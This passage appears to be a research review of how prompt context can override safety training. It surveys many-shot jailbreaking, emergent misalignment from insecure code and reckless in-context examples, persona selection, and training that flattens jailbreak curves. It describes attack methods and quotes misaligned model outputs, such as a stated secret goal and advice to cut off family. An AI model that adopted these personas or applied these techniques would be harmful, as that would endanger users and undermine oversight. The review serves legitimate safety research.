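Training can include only a tiny fraction of the contexts a model could be given. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible contexts of just 1,000 tokens. For any given disposition, there may be many contexts that override it.

The usual reply is that models generalise, so training does not need to cover every context. A child who learns not to take orders from strangers does not need a separate lesson for each stranger. Similarly, models usually answer sensibly in long conversations, even though almost every one is new to them.

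Wallace and colleagues tested this by leaving three kinds of attack out of the hierarchy training: jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password from the system message, and instructions hidden in the results of tools other than web browsing. The trained model did better than the comparison model on all of them, by up to 34%. This is good evidence that the model had learned something more general than a list of attacks.

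It is less clear what the model had learned. In the jailbreak tests, Wallace and colleagues put the jailbreak text in the system message, which the hierarchy ranks highest, so comparing ranks alone would not have led the model to ignore it. The model may have become more likely to reject text that resembles an attack, which would also explain why it refused some harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. This tendency is useful but less dependable than a rule about sources, because an attacker can change the wording.

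Trained behaviour also has to generalise more reliably when somebody is searching for exceptions, because a model that performs well on average can still often be attacked successfully. If a model fails in one context out of a million, an ordinary user would almost never see a failure, but an attacker who tried ten million random variations would find about ten. A better search method would find as many in fewer attempts.

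Even when nobody is searching for an agent's weak points, its context may grow far longer than those in training and contain unfamiliar mixtures of material. The hierarchy tests mostly involve a single hostile message in a short exchange, and they show that a model can learn to discount an instruction from an untrusted source. They don't show that it can read a hundred documents without its judgement gradually changing. Ranking sources also helps little when the material comes from a legitimate source, such as examples from a user or notes that the agent wrote itself and has to rely on.

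### Do models update as Bayes' rule requires?

The view that training sets only a starting probability assumes that Bayes' rule describes how models learn from context. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested that assumption in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* with a requirement called the martingale property. A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value.

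Imagine that a model has seen 50 flips of a biased coin and expects heads with a probability of 0.7. It now makes up another 25 flips and adds them to its context. These flips contain no new information about the coin, because the model invented them. Any one invented sequence may shift the prediction, but over many sequences the shifts should cancel out. For every later flip k, therefore:

P(next flip is heads | real flips) = average of P(flip k is heads | real flips, invented flips)

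If the average moves, the model is learning from evidence that it made up. The average stays fixed for a Bayesian learner when the order of the data does not matter, as with coin flips.

Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They showed the models 50 coin flips and had them generate the next 25 or 100. Over 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, deviations were more common. The models did worse with numbers drawn from a bell curve, where all but GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated when the data consisted of short descriptions of patients, each with or without a symptom and a disease.

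A second check concerned uncertainty, which should shrink at a known rate as data accumulates. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when given little data. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

Small errors could explain part of this result. Falck and colleagues note that even a low chance of departing from the Bayesian method at each step adds up over a long sequence. With a 1% chance per flip, the probability of at least one departure is 22% over 25 flips and 63% over 100. They therefore kept most of their tests short and allowed for some error. All the data was synthetic, and the models are now old.

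In a partial reply, "Enough coin flips can make LLMs act Bayesian", Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models often begin with skewed expectations about a coin but revise them roughly as Bayes' rule requires once they have seen enough flips. Most of the remaining error came from the starting expectations rather than the revisions. The two findings are compatible, because Gupta and colleagues studied how models respond to flips supplied by the researchers, while Falck and colleagues studied how models continue from flips the models had generated themselves.

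Arora and colleagues are similarly cautious. They do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners, because formulas with no basis in Bayes' rule fitted their data about as well as the Bayesian one.

These results mean that Bayes' rule is a useful approximation of how context affects trained behaviour, but not a guarantee. A model that departs from the rule could fail to update on relevant evidence, or change its behaviour in response to text that contains no evidence. Falck and colleagues also noticed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coin test than the largest GPT-3 model, and suggest that instruction training may be the reason. If so, post-training changed both the models' initial behaviour and how they learn from context. That would support the view that training governs the response to context, though the change here was an unintended loss of consistency.

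### Does early training hold better than late training?

Some researchers hope to make good dispositions more durable by instilling them earlier in training. They add suitable documents to pretraining, or to midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and instruction training. A model might then learn a value the way it learns facts about the world, rather than as a style of answering added later.

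Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) review evidence for this view in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They cite Ji and colleagues, who found that further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining lasted much longer. They also cite Tice and colleagues, who found that pretraining on documents about well-aligned AI systems made models better aligned, and that the effect survived post-training.

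Brazilek and Tidmarsh ran their own experiment on compassion for animals, a value that ordinary safety training largely does not address. They generated a few thousand documents, such as institutional reports, that linked being a helpful and honest AI with concern for other creatures. For comparison, they wrote questions and compassionate answers with similar content. A model trained on the documents scored 77% on a 26-question test about the treatment of animals, compared with 40% for one trained on the questions and answers.

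The difference is large, but early training may not be the cause. The model trained on documents learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens, about 27 times as many as the other model. Both models also started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had already post-trained. The comparison is therefore better evidence about training on documents versus dialogues than about early versus late training.

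The advantage may not last either. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that it disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, although they also list robustness to later fine-tuning among their contributions. They suggest that developers may need extra steps to preserve such values through the rest of training.

All these experiments test whether a disposition survives later changes to the weights, which is different from whether it resists context. Fine-tuning can erase a disposition by altering the circuitry that produces it. Context changes only the input to that circuitry, so a long prompt could still override a disposition that survives fine-tuning, and the disposition would return once the prompt was gone.

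The durability of early training can also be a problem for developers. If behaviour learned in pretraining is hard to erase, so are the harmful patterns that a base model learns there, which a jailbreak brings back. Adding documents about good conduct would make good behaviour more likely, but it would not necessarily remove those patterns.

To test resistance to context, researchers could train the same disposition into one model early and another late, adjusting the training until both show it equally often without any examples. They could then add contrary examples to the context and measure the log-odds of the contrary behaviour at each step. If early training makes the disposition more resistant to context, the log-odds will rise more slowly in the first model. If they rise at the same rate in both, early training has only made the disposition harder to remove by fine-tuning.

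## The view that context selects among characters the model already knows

Pretraining text includes novels, screenplays, interviews and forum arguments, and predicting how they continue requires some understanding of the people in them. A model that can continue a story about a jealous colleague, for example, has learned something about how jealous people behave. On the third view, pretraining leaves a model able to produce many characters, and post-training makes one of them, a helpful assistant, the default. The model then uses text in the context as evidence about which character is speaking, so a successful jailbreak, on this view, works by bringing out a character who never had the assistant's scruples.

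### Simulators and role play

"Simulators", an essay published by a writer called janus in September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, is an early statement of this idea. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, earlier writers on AI safety had debated whether the safest AI to build would be an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that follows orders or an oracle that answers questions. janus argued that GPT is none of these and compared it to the laws of physics, which apply equally to a thief, a saint and a falling rock. On this comparison, a character that GPT produces can have goals that GPT itself does not have, just as a thief's goals are not goals of the laws of physics.

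In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) applied the idea to chatbots. A chatbot built from a base model starts with a short script that introduces a helpful AI and gives some sample dialogue, and the model continues in that character. The conversation then adds to this description and can overwrite it, so a user can lead the model into a different character, on purpose or by accident. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and told others that it loved them. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the rejected lover and the AI that attacks humans to protect itself are both stock characters in fiction.

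They also warn against picturing the model as an actor who has chosen a part in advance. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, tries to guess it in 20 questions and gives up. The chatbot then names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, because it never chose one. In the same way, a model assigns some probability to every character that is consistent with the conversation so far. This is the averaging over concepts that Xie and colleagues described, with characters as the concepts.

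Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models and said it was unclear how reinforcement learning affected their account. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the account to post-trained assistants such as Anthropic's Claude. They treat each training example as evidence about what the assistant is like, which makes characters who would have given that response more probable and others less so. Post-training leaves a range of possible assistants, and the context narrows it further. On this account, many-shot jailbreaking works because hundreds of compliant answers are overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything.

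Assistants show traces of the human characters they draw on. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Anthropic says that human-like behaviour appears to be the default, and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it.

### Predictions that go beyond a low starting probability

On this view, examples of one behaviour can make another more likely because the same character tends to produce both. Suppose a reckless character has a starting probability of 0.001, and each reckless answer about money is 20 times as likely from that character as from the usual assistant. Three such answers raise the character's log-odds from −6.9 to about +2.1, a probability of 0.89. Suppose also that the reckless character gives harmful advice on half of all other subjects, and the usual assistant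 almost never does. The chance of harmful advice about moving abroad then rises from about 1 in 2,000 to 44%, even though the examples were all about money. If each behaviour had its own separate prior, the examples would make only reckless financial advice more likely.

Some fine-tuning experiments show this kind of spread. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code later expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world, an effect called emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues explain that a person who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more probable. Similarly, a model trained to use archaic names for birds claimed that the United States had 38 states, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century. When researchers changed the training prompts so that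 the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the same code no longer made the model broadly misaligned. This is good evidence for the theory, because we can infer little about a person's character from insecure code they wrote on request.

The theory also predicts how a model will behave when it departs from its default character. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, including a sentence about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that Anthropic's training encouraged this goal, but paperclip-making is a standard example in writing about AI takeover.

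A dozen or so words were enough to produce that change, and the theory allows for sudden switches. However, suddenness alone does not favour the theory, because a single behaviour with a low prior can also go from rare to common over a few examples, as the S-shaped curve of Bigelow and colleagues shows. Finding many unrelated behaviours that change after the same number of examples would be more informative.

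One objection is that these explanations came after the results. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory could also have explained the code experiment if it had produced no malice. Its defenders can reply that the training examples contained flaws for no apparent reason, which looks more like sabotage than carelessness. The bird names answer the objection better, because it is hard to see how they could have suggested the present day.

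Near-gibberish strings are harder for the theory to explain. Researchers can find them by automated search, and adding one to a harmful request can make a model comply. No ordinary character would be more willing to help after reading such a string. Marks and colleagues suggest that the strings exploit faults in the network and so disrupt its portrayal of the assistant. They may be right, but treating exceptions as faults makes the theory harder to test. Their explanation also implies that some of the ways context overrides training have nothing to do with selecting a character.

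### Broad misalignment from a few examples

A more direct test puts the narrow examples in the context without changing the weights. In "Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning", Afonin and colleagues (2025) reported that such examples can produce misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They attributed this to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to prioritise the context made the effect larger.

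Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with tighter controls. Each prompt contained eight reckless answers to questions about investing or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 new questions, most on other subjects. One version presented the eight questions and answers as worked examples, with a space for the next answer. The other left out the eight questions and presented their answers as excerpts from documents. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the replies, and only coherent replies could count as misaligned.

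They used ten different sets of eight examples on each subject. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned replies to 30.6% of questions after the finance examples and 32.3% after the sports examples. When it read the same answers as documents, the figures were 0.6% and 0.8%. The effect was almost as large on the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. One reply advised a user who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off contact with friends and family at home. Human raters who did not know which prompt had produced each reply found similar rates in a sample.

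The persona view explains the gap between the two versions. A worked example shows how the assistant answers, while a document shows how somebody else writes. Liu and colleagues then presented one set of eight finance answers in several other ways:

| How Gemini received the same reckless answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0% |
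| A log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to imitate it | 52.3% |
| Documents, with an instruction to imitate them | 68.0% |

No replies were misaligned when the prompt included an instruction to imitate safe answers, but 68.8% were when it described a misaligned character without giving any examples. A description can therefore substitute for examples, as one would expect if examples work by pointing to a character.

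Another experiment by Liu and colleagues fits this view less well. They put the reckless answers into a real chat history, as the model's own earlier replies. Gemini then gave misaligned replies to at most 4.8% of new questions, unless the user also asked it to continue in the same manner. Worked examples pasted into a single message had produced misaligned replies to between 53% and 68% of the same questions. If context is evidence about the assistant's character, the assistant's own earlier replies should be some of the best evidence. Perhaps Gemini treated the pasted examples as a request to continue in the same way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would also explain why imitating harmful answers produces harm but imitating safe ones does not.

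The effect also did not grow with more evidence. In a separate run, two finance examples produced 40.6% misaligned replies, eight produced 39.7% and 64 produced 7.8%. Refusals were more common with longer prompts, possibly because a long series of reckless answers looks more like an attack. This run used a single set of examples, so the drop might have come from which examples were added rather than how many.

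Other models were much less susceptible. The finance examples produced 10.9% misaligned replies in xAI's Grok 4.1 and 1.6% in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, although examples of false beliefs raised Kimi's rate to 6.2%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies, but each of their tests had only 32 replies, so the true rate could be as high as about 10%. Several open models from Qwen and Mistral showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or wrote incoherent text.

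The training data for all these models presumably describes plenty of reckless people, so the results are unlikely to come from differences in which characters the models know. Training seems to have made them give different weight to the same examples, as the second view would predict. For Grok, the source of the examples also mattered. When a user asked it to continue a series of reckless finance answers, it gave misaligned replies 35.2% of the time if the answers were its own earlier replies and 1.0% if they had come from a tool. The source made little difference for Gemini, but a system message telling it to treat the answers as untrusted evidence cut its rate of misaligned replies from between 40% and 56% to 0 out of 105.

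### Trait directions inside the network

If context and training both select characters, they should have similar effects inside the network. Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Their method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The vector is a difference between two averages, like the one Bigelow and colleagues used for activation steering. Researchers can add or subtract it to strengthen or weaken the trait. They can also monitor a model without changing it by measuring how far its activity has moved along the vector.

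Marks and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Training data, system instructions and examples in the context could all move a model along these vectors. The vector for evil broke down into smaller components, such as ones for insults and psychological manipulation, which were active on pretraining text with that content. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a component that strongly controlled emergent misalignment after fine-tuning and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

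These findings suggest that a prompt and fine-tuning can change a trait through the same part of the network, but the two changes may differ in other respects. A persona vector measures only one trait, so two interventions can move a model equally far along it and still have quite different effects elsewhere, just as flu and heatstroke both raise body temperature but affect the body differently. Unlike the effect of a prompt, the effect of fine-tuning also carries over to new conversations.

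Liu and colleagues looked in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B for a similar direction behind their own results. They found one that marked the combination of harmful answers and an instruction to continue them. However, adding it did not make the model misaligned, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment any more clearly than subtracting the control directions did.

### Is a change of character a change of values?

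Suppose a prompt makes a considerate assistant reckless for one conversation. In one sense its values have not changed, just as a novelist does not become a murderer by writing a convincing one. The weights are the same, the model can play the same characters as before, and the considerate assistant returns in the next conversation. Shanahan and colleagues say that the underlying simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, and that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down".

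The opposing argument is that the character is what acts in the world. Shanahan and colleagues accept much of this. If a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, a user can lose real money to it even if it was only playing a thief. Marks and colleagues go further and attribute beliefs, goals and values to the assistant character, while calling it fraught to attribute them to the network. If they are right, a developer who says that a model values honesty is describing the character, and that honesty no longer protects anyone once context has replaced the character.

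The comparison with a novelist is also flawed, because a simulator with no goals has no values that could make it stop. A novelist keeps her own values while she writes and can stop when the story becomes dangerous.

Part of this dispute is about the word "values". It can mean the dispositions of a fresh copy of the model, which matter to a developer deciding whether to retrain it, or whatever is guiding the model's actions now, which matters to a person whose files it is deleting. There is also a factual question about whether training attaches good dispositions only to the assistant character or spreads them through the whole network.

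Marks and colleagues have some evidence that the assistant's preferences also affect what a post-trained model writes for other characters. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. Heads meant the model would get a simple probability problem, and tails meant it would have to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, which matched the assistant's preferences. Over many variants of this test, the base model usually treated the two as about equally likely.

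When Marks and colleagues gave the same model the opening of a document on how to make anthrax, with no assistant in the text, it always changed the subject. A disposition that extends to everything a model writes may therefore survive a change of character. Both tests involve extreme harm, though, and Gemini's advice to the lonely user suggests that a milder disposition, such as giving sensible advice, can disappear when the character changes.

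### Agents that resemble no character

This view assumes that a model's behaviour comes from characters in its pretraining text, but reinforcement learning can produce behaviour without them. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go better than any human without seeing any human games, so they did not learn to pursue victory from characters in text. A language model that spends much of its training being rewarded for success on long tasks could also become an agent that no text describes.

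Marks and colleagues describe a range of possible relationships between the network and the assistant it plays. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth" with alien goals that plays the assistant for its own reasons. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no goals of its own. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters for a purpose none of them has. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to answer as Bob on the Olympics and as Alice on everything else. The model would then be deceiving the user even though Bob's denials were truthful.

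They also give reasons to expect that characters will remain important. Adapting an existing ability is easier than building a new one, just as the same forelimb evolved into both wings and flippers. Most post-training still consists of dialogues in which the assistant behaves like a helpful, knowledgeable person. One comparison of models before and after post-training found that under 1% of their internal features were new. However, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles appear to have learned the skill from scratch.

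Marks and colleagues say their theory did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, though they base this on impression rather than measurement. They expect that much more post-training would create more opportunities for agency that does not come from a character. Training could also gradually change the assistant until it no longer resembled anyone in the pretraining text.

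If that happened, context might have less power over the model, because examples of human behaviour would be poor evidence about an agent unlike any human. It would then be harder to dislodge good dispositions, and also harder to correct bad ones with instructions. Developers would also be less able to use familiar stories to predict the model's behaviour. Today they can guess that a model pushed out of its usual character may start talking about paperclips, because they have read the same stories about AI that the model learned from.

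## Does safety training slow learning from examples or only delay its effect?

If safety training only lowers the starting probability of a behaviour, enough examples in the prompt will still bring it back, though more are needed than before training. If training also reduces how much the model learns from those examples, the behaviour returns more slowly or not at all. Researchers can measure the difference with many-shot jailbreaking by varying the number of examples and recording how the probability of the unwanted behaviour changes.

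### Up to 256 examples

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reported measurements of this kind for contexts with up to 256 examples of unwanted behaviour. It tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on a yes-or-no questionnaire about psychopathy. About 128 examples were enough for all five to give the psychopathic answer almost every time.

Harmful requests took more examples. The researchers sorted these requests into four categories, such as deception and discrimination, and counted how often Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer:

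| Examples in the context | Harmful answers, lowest category | Harmful answers, highest category |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 1% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% |
| 128 | 29% | 64% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% |

The longest of these prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the rates were still rising at that length. Claude 2.0 needed far fewer examples to start insulting people who had asked harmless questions. It did so more than half the time after about eight examples and more than 90% of the time after 256. The number of examples needed therefore depends heavily on the behaviour, even within one model.

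All five models date from 2023, and their exact figures are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers still use the method and still argue about how to interpret the curves.

### The power law

Anil and colleagues also found that the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the unwanted answers followed a power law in the number of examples, n:

NLL = C × n^(−α) + K

K is a floor. If K were 5, the probability of the behaviour would level off near e^(−5), or 0.7%, however many examples the context held. If K is 0, the NLL falls towards zero and the behaviour becomes almost certain in the end. In that case the law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes:

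ln(NLL) = ln(C) − α × ln(n)

C sets the height of the line, or its intercept, and the exponent α sets how steeply it falls. The number of examples that brings the NLL down to a chosen value L is:

n = (C / L)^(1/α)

With α at 0.5, this is the square of C/L, so doubling C quadruples the number of examples needed. The table uses invented values of C and α, with K at 0, and shows how many examples it takes for the NLL to fall to 0.7, which corresponds to a probability of about one half.

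| C | α | Probability after one example | Examples needed for a probability of one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,100 | 100 |
| 14 | 0.5 | 1 in 1.2 million | 400 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 1 in 1,100 | 10,000 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 in 1,100 | never |

Doubling C makes the behaviour about a thousand times less likely after one example, but eliciting it then takes only 300 more examples than before. Halving α makes no difference after one example, but eliciting the behaviour then takes 9,900 more. The crossover formula of Bigelow and colleagues follows the same arithmetic, with the prior in place of C.

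Anil and colleagues found that ordinary learning from examples also followed power laws. They tested the base model behind Claude 2.0 on six sets of harmless questions, including logic puzzles and trivia. They suspect that the same mechanism produces both kinds of learning. If so, a developer may struggle to remove one and keep the other.

They also showed how a power law could arise without any Bayesian reasoning. In their account, one attention head averages lists of numbers, one from each example, and the rest of the network uses only this average. The average is noisy when there are few examples, but as n grows it approaches a fixed value, and its mean squared distance from that value shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Over many prompts, errors in opposite directions cancel out but their squares do not, so the gap between the average probability of the behaviour and its limit also shrinks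 in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. Anil and colleagues left it to others to check whether real models work this way.

### What training did to the curve

In the central experiment, Anil and colleagues fitted the power law to snapshots of a model taken at several points in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The intercept rose as training went on, so the unwanted behaviour became rarer when the prompt contained few examples, but the exponent did not fall.

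This training contained no many-shot prompts, so the model may never have learned to handle them. The researchers therefore built a training set in which up to ten examples of bad behaviour came before a question, and the correct response was always harmless. They trained on up to a billion tokens of this data and tested with up to 30 examples. The intercept rose again, and the exponent stayed roughly the same. In reinforcement learning with a smaller version of Claude 2.0, similar prompts replaced the usual safety prompts. The result was the same, even when these new prompts made up half of all the training prompts.

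Anil and colleagues concluded that more training of the usual kind would delay the behaviour but not prevent it at every context length. A delay might be enough for a model that can read only a short context. They left open the possibility that a different kind of training would lower the exponent or raise the floor K, neither of which had changed noticeably.

After enough supervised training, the curve for good answers went flat. Examples of good answers no longer made them more likely, because the model was already giving them at close to its maximum rate. But examples of the opposite behaviour still made that behaviour more likely.

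Taken literally, a higher intercept with an unchanged exponent means that each example moves the trained model further than it moved the untrained one. With α at 0.5 and C at 7, going from one example to four lowers the NLL from 7 to 3.5. With C at 14, the same step lowers it from 14 to 7, which is twice as many nats. A training method that only lowered the prior would instead subtract the same amount from the log-odds at every length, and for rare behaviour this would make the line on the logarithmic plot a little flatter. Wolf and colleagues suggested something similar to the literal reading when they estimated that bad behaviour is stronger evidence in a chat model than in a base model.

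The plots may not be precise enough to settle this. The NLL of a full written answer is summed over all its tokens, and it was between 100 and 160 nats for insults and more than 500 for deceptive answers. Subtracting ten nats from the log-odds would hardly change the slope of a line at values that large.

### A law with separate parts for the prior and the learning

Arora and colleagues wanted a curve whose parameters had separate meanings. In the simplest version of their law, a model weighs two hypotheses, that the behaviour in the examples applies and that it does not. The first has a prior probability of ρ. An example has a probability of P if the behaviour applies and Q if it does not. After n examples, the probability of the next one is:

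p = [ ρ × P^(kn+1) + (1 − ρ) × Q^(kn+1) ] / [ ρ × P^(kn) + (1 − ρ) × Q^(kn) ]

This is a weighted average of P and Q, and the weight moves towards P as examples accumulate. The factor k is the efficiency of learning. It allows one example to count for more or less than one full Bayesian update, since examples vary in length and in how informative they are. The log-odds of the first hypothesis are:

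ln( ρ / (1 − ρ) ) + k × n × ln(P / Q)

The prior ρ therefore sets how long the behaviour is delayed, while k and the ratio of P to Q set how fast it returns. The probability of the behaviour cannot rise above P. If P is 0.8, Q is 0.1 and k is 0.1, each example adds about 0.21 nats, and a behaviour with a prior of 0.001 reaches even odds after about 33 examples. Training that cut the prior to one in a million would raise this to about 66. Training that cut P to 0.2 would have a more lasting effect, because no number of examples could then bring out the behaviour in more than a fifth of answers. Arora and colleagues describe P as a model's knowledge of a behaviour, and they ask whether post-training changes this knowledge or only the prior.

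They first checked the law on small networks built like OpenAI's GPT-2, which they trained on artificial text from five sources in equal amounts. The fitted priors came out roughly equal, matching the equal mix of sources. When fitted to the first 5% of a curve, the law predicted the rest with an error of about 5%, compared with 6% for the power law and 8% to 11% for two other formulas.

They then fine-tuned the networks on text from one favoured source. The amount of text ranged from 1% to 100% of that in five passes through the pretraining data. At some point in this range, the prior jumped towards the favoured source. With smaller amounts of training, the networks retained what they had learned about the other sources, and examples could shift them back to those sources. With larger amounts, that knowledge faded and examples became less effective. Supervised training may therefore change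 only the prior until there is enough of it to weaken that knowledge too.

Preference training changed both the prior and what the networks had learned about every source, so the claim that training changes only the prior does not hold for all training.

Arora and colleagues tested real models by filling the context with examples from two sets of reasoning questions, three personality questionnaires and a set of harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, post-training lowered the prior for harmful answers and unpleasant personalities but did not prevent them. With enough examples, the fitted law still gave a probability close to 1 that the behaviour applied.

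The post-trained model was generally better than the base model at learning from examples, except on the harmful requests. Training may have slightly weakened learning on those requests, although Arora and colleagues interpret the fitted curves as a change in the prior.

The Bayesian law also fits real models no better than the other three formulas. Across seven post-trained models, its average error was 16.3%, while the others had errors between 16.0% and 16.8%. The choice of formula matters because the formulas give different predictions for how much a lower prior delays the effect of the examples. Lowering the prior from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the delay under the Bayesian law, but roughly quadruples it under a power law with an exponent of 0.5. A developer who wants to know whether a model is safe at 10,000 examples, but can test only 500, gets a different answer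 from each formula.

### Evidence or length?

Arora and colleagues discarded the last tenth of every context because many models degrade near the limit of their context window. Perhaps safety training fails in long contexts because models handle length badly, and the examples contribute little.

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. They chose 50 clearly harmful questions that the models refused when the context was short. In one comparison, they filled the same length with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. The rate of harmful answers depended mostly on the length of the context and much less on the number of examples. If examples worked as evidence, 2,048 should have been far more effective than 128.

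In a further test, harmless questions and answers weakened the Llama models' refusals as much as harmful ones did, and often more. Ordinary prose and meaningless filler weakened them too. The evidence account could explain the effect of the harmless questions and answers, because a long run of answered questions suggests an assistant who answers everything, but this explanation doesn't cover filler, which contains no evidence about how any assistant behaves.

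The main experiments opened with an instruction that itself invited misbehaviour, which seriously complicates the results. When Kim and colleagues used a neutral instruction, the models mostly kept refusing until the context was close to its maximum length. Longer contexts may therefore have weakened the models' resistance to a bad instruction rather than produced harmful answers on their own. The choice of questions could also slightly exaggerate the effect, because the models had refused all 50 at the start and random variation could only increase the number of harmful answers.

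Kim and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and it behaved as the evidence account predicts. Harmful examples made harmful answers more common, and harmless examples did not. The post-trained version resisted the harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to the harmless ones. A lower prior could explain the greater resistance but not the greater vulnerability, so post-training seems to have created a vulnerability to long prompts, at least in this model.

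One way to distinguish accumulated evidence from degradation is to check whether a model adopts the particular behaviour in the examples. A muddled model would answer a yes-or-no questionnaire at random and match a psychopathic persona about half the time, but the five models in the 2024 experiments matched it almost every time. There is also no obvious reason why a muddled model would insult somebody who had asked a polite question. Accumulated evidence explains these behaviours much better than degradation does. Answers to harmful requests are more ambiguous, because a post-trained model whose habit of refusing had failed would often help with such a request even if the examples had not taught it to comply.

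Performance on harmless tasks can also help show whether a long prompt has degraded the model. If a model starts helping with crime at the same prompt length at which it starts getting arithmetic wrong, degradation may be the cause. Models can degrade well before the context is full. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), the accuracy of two of Google's Gemini models on algebra problems levelled off at around ten examples, and in most cases fell once there were more than 50. The paper suggests that longer prompts overloaded the models. Experiments on many-shot jailbreaking should therefore include a harmless task of the same length to check whether the model still works properly.

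The cleanest test would hold the context length fixed and vary only the proportion of filler to examples of the unwanted behaviour. Researchers could start with 50,000 tokens of filler, then replace a tenth of it with examples, then half, then all of it. Any change in the log-odds would have to come from the examples. They could also lengthen a context of pure filler to measure the effect of length alone. Running both tests with a neutral instruction, on the base and post-trained versions of the same model, would show how much of each effect training had caused.

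The fix depends on whether the examples or the length of the context makes the model stop refusing. If the model treats the examples as evidence, it has to learn to discount them. If length is the problem, training on bad examples doesn't address the cause, and making the model better at handling long contexts in general might also help it keep refusing in them.

### Training that flattens the curve

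Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning on safe responses to prompts that contain demonstrations of unsafe behaviour. According to Meta, this effectively neutralised even prompts with 256 demonstrations.

Arora and colleagues found that the smallest Llama 3.1 model remained susceptible. Differences in method may explain why their results disagree with Meta's. Meta counted violations of its safety rules, while Arora and colleagues measured probabilities, which can rise a long way before violations become common. Arora and colleagues also included unpleasant personalities, which Meta may not have trained against.

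In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tried to change the slope of the curve in the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They prepared about 4,000 training examples. Some had a context full of harmful answers or insults, followed by a final reply in which the assistant refused or answered politely. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples. They included the puzzles to preserve the model's general ability to learn from context.

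They then tested the model with up to 48 examples, or 28 for one set of longer ones. Two of the four test sets came from sources that they had not used in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether the replies were appropriate:

| Test set | Original model, no examples | Original model, most examples | Retrained model, most examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, source used in training | 95% | 56% | 98% |
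| Harmful requests, first new source | 99% | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, second new source | 99% | 79% | 96% |
| Insults, source used in training | 98% | 4% | 100% |

Both the replies and the slope changed. On three of the four sets, the slope became flat or slightly reversed, so further examples no longer made the bad answer more likely. Anil and colleagues had looked for this effect but did not find it.

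The retrained model could still learn from harmless examples. When it had to infer an unstated rule about strings of ones and zeros, it did as well as the original with up to 64 examples. It also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous. The main drawback was a change of style. In ordinary long conversations, judges comparing the two models' replies side by side preferred the original's about 53% of the time and the retrained model's about 20%, although they rarely called either inappropriate. Ackerman and Panickssery think more varied conversations in the training set would fix this.

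So safety training can slow learning from bad examples without slowing learning in general, at least in a small model. The second view in this debate depends on this being possible, which the 2024 experiments had cast doubt on.

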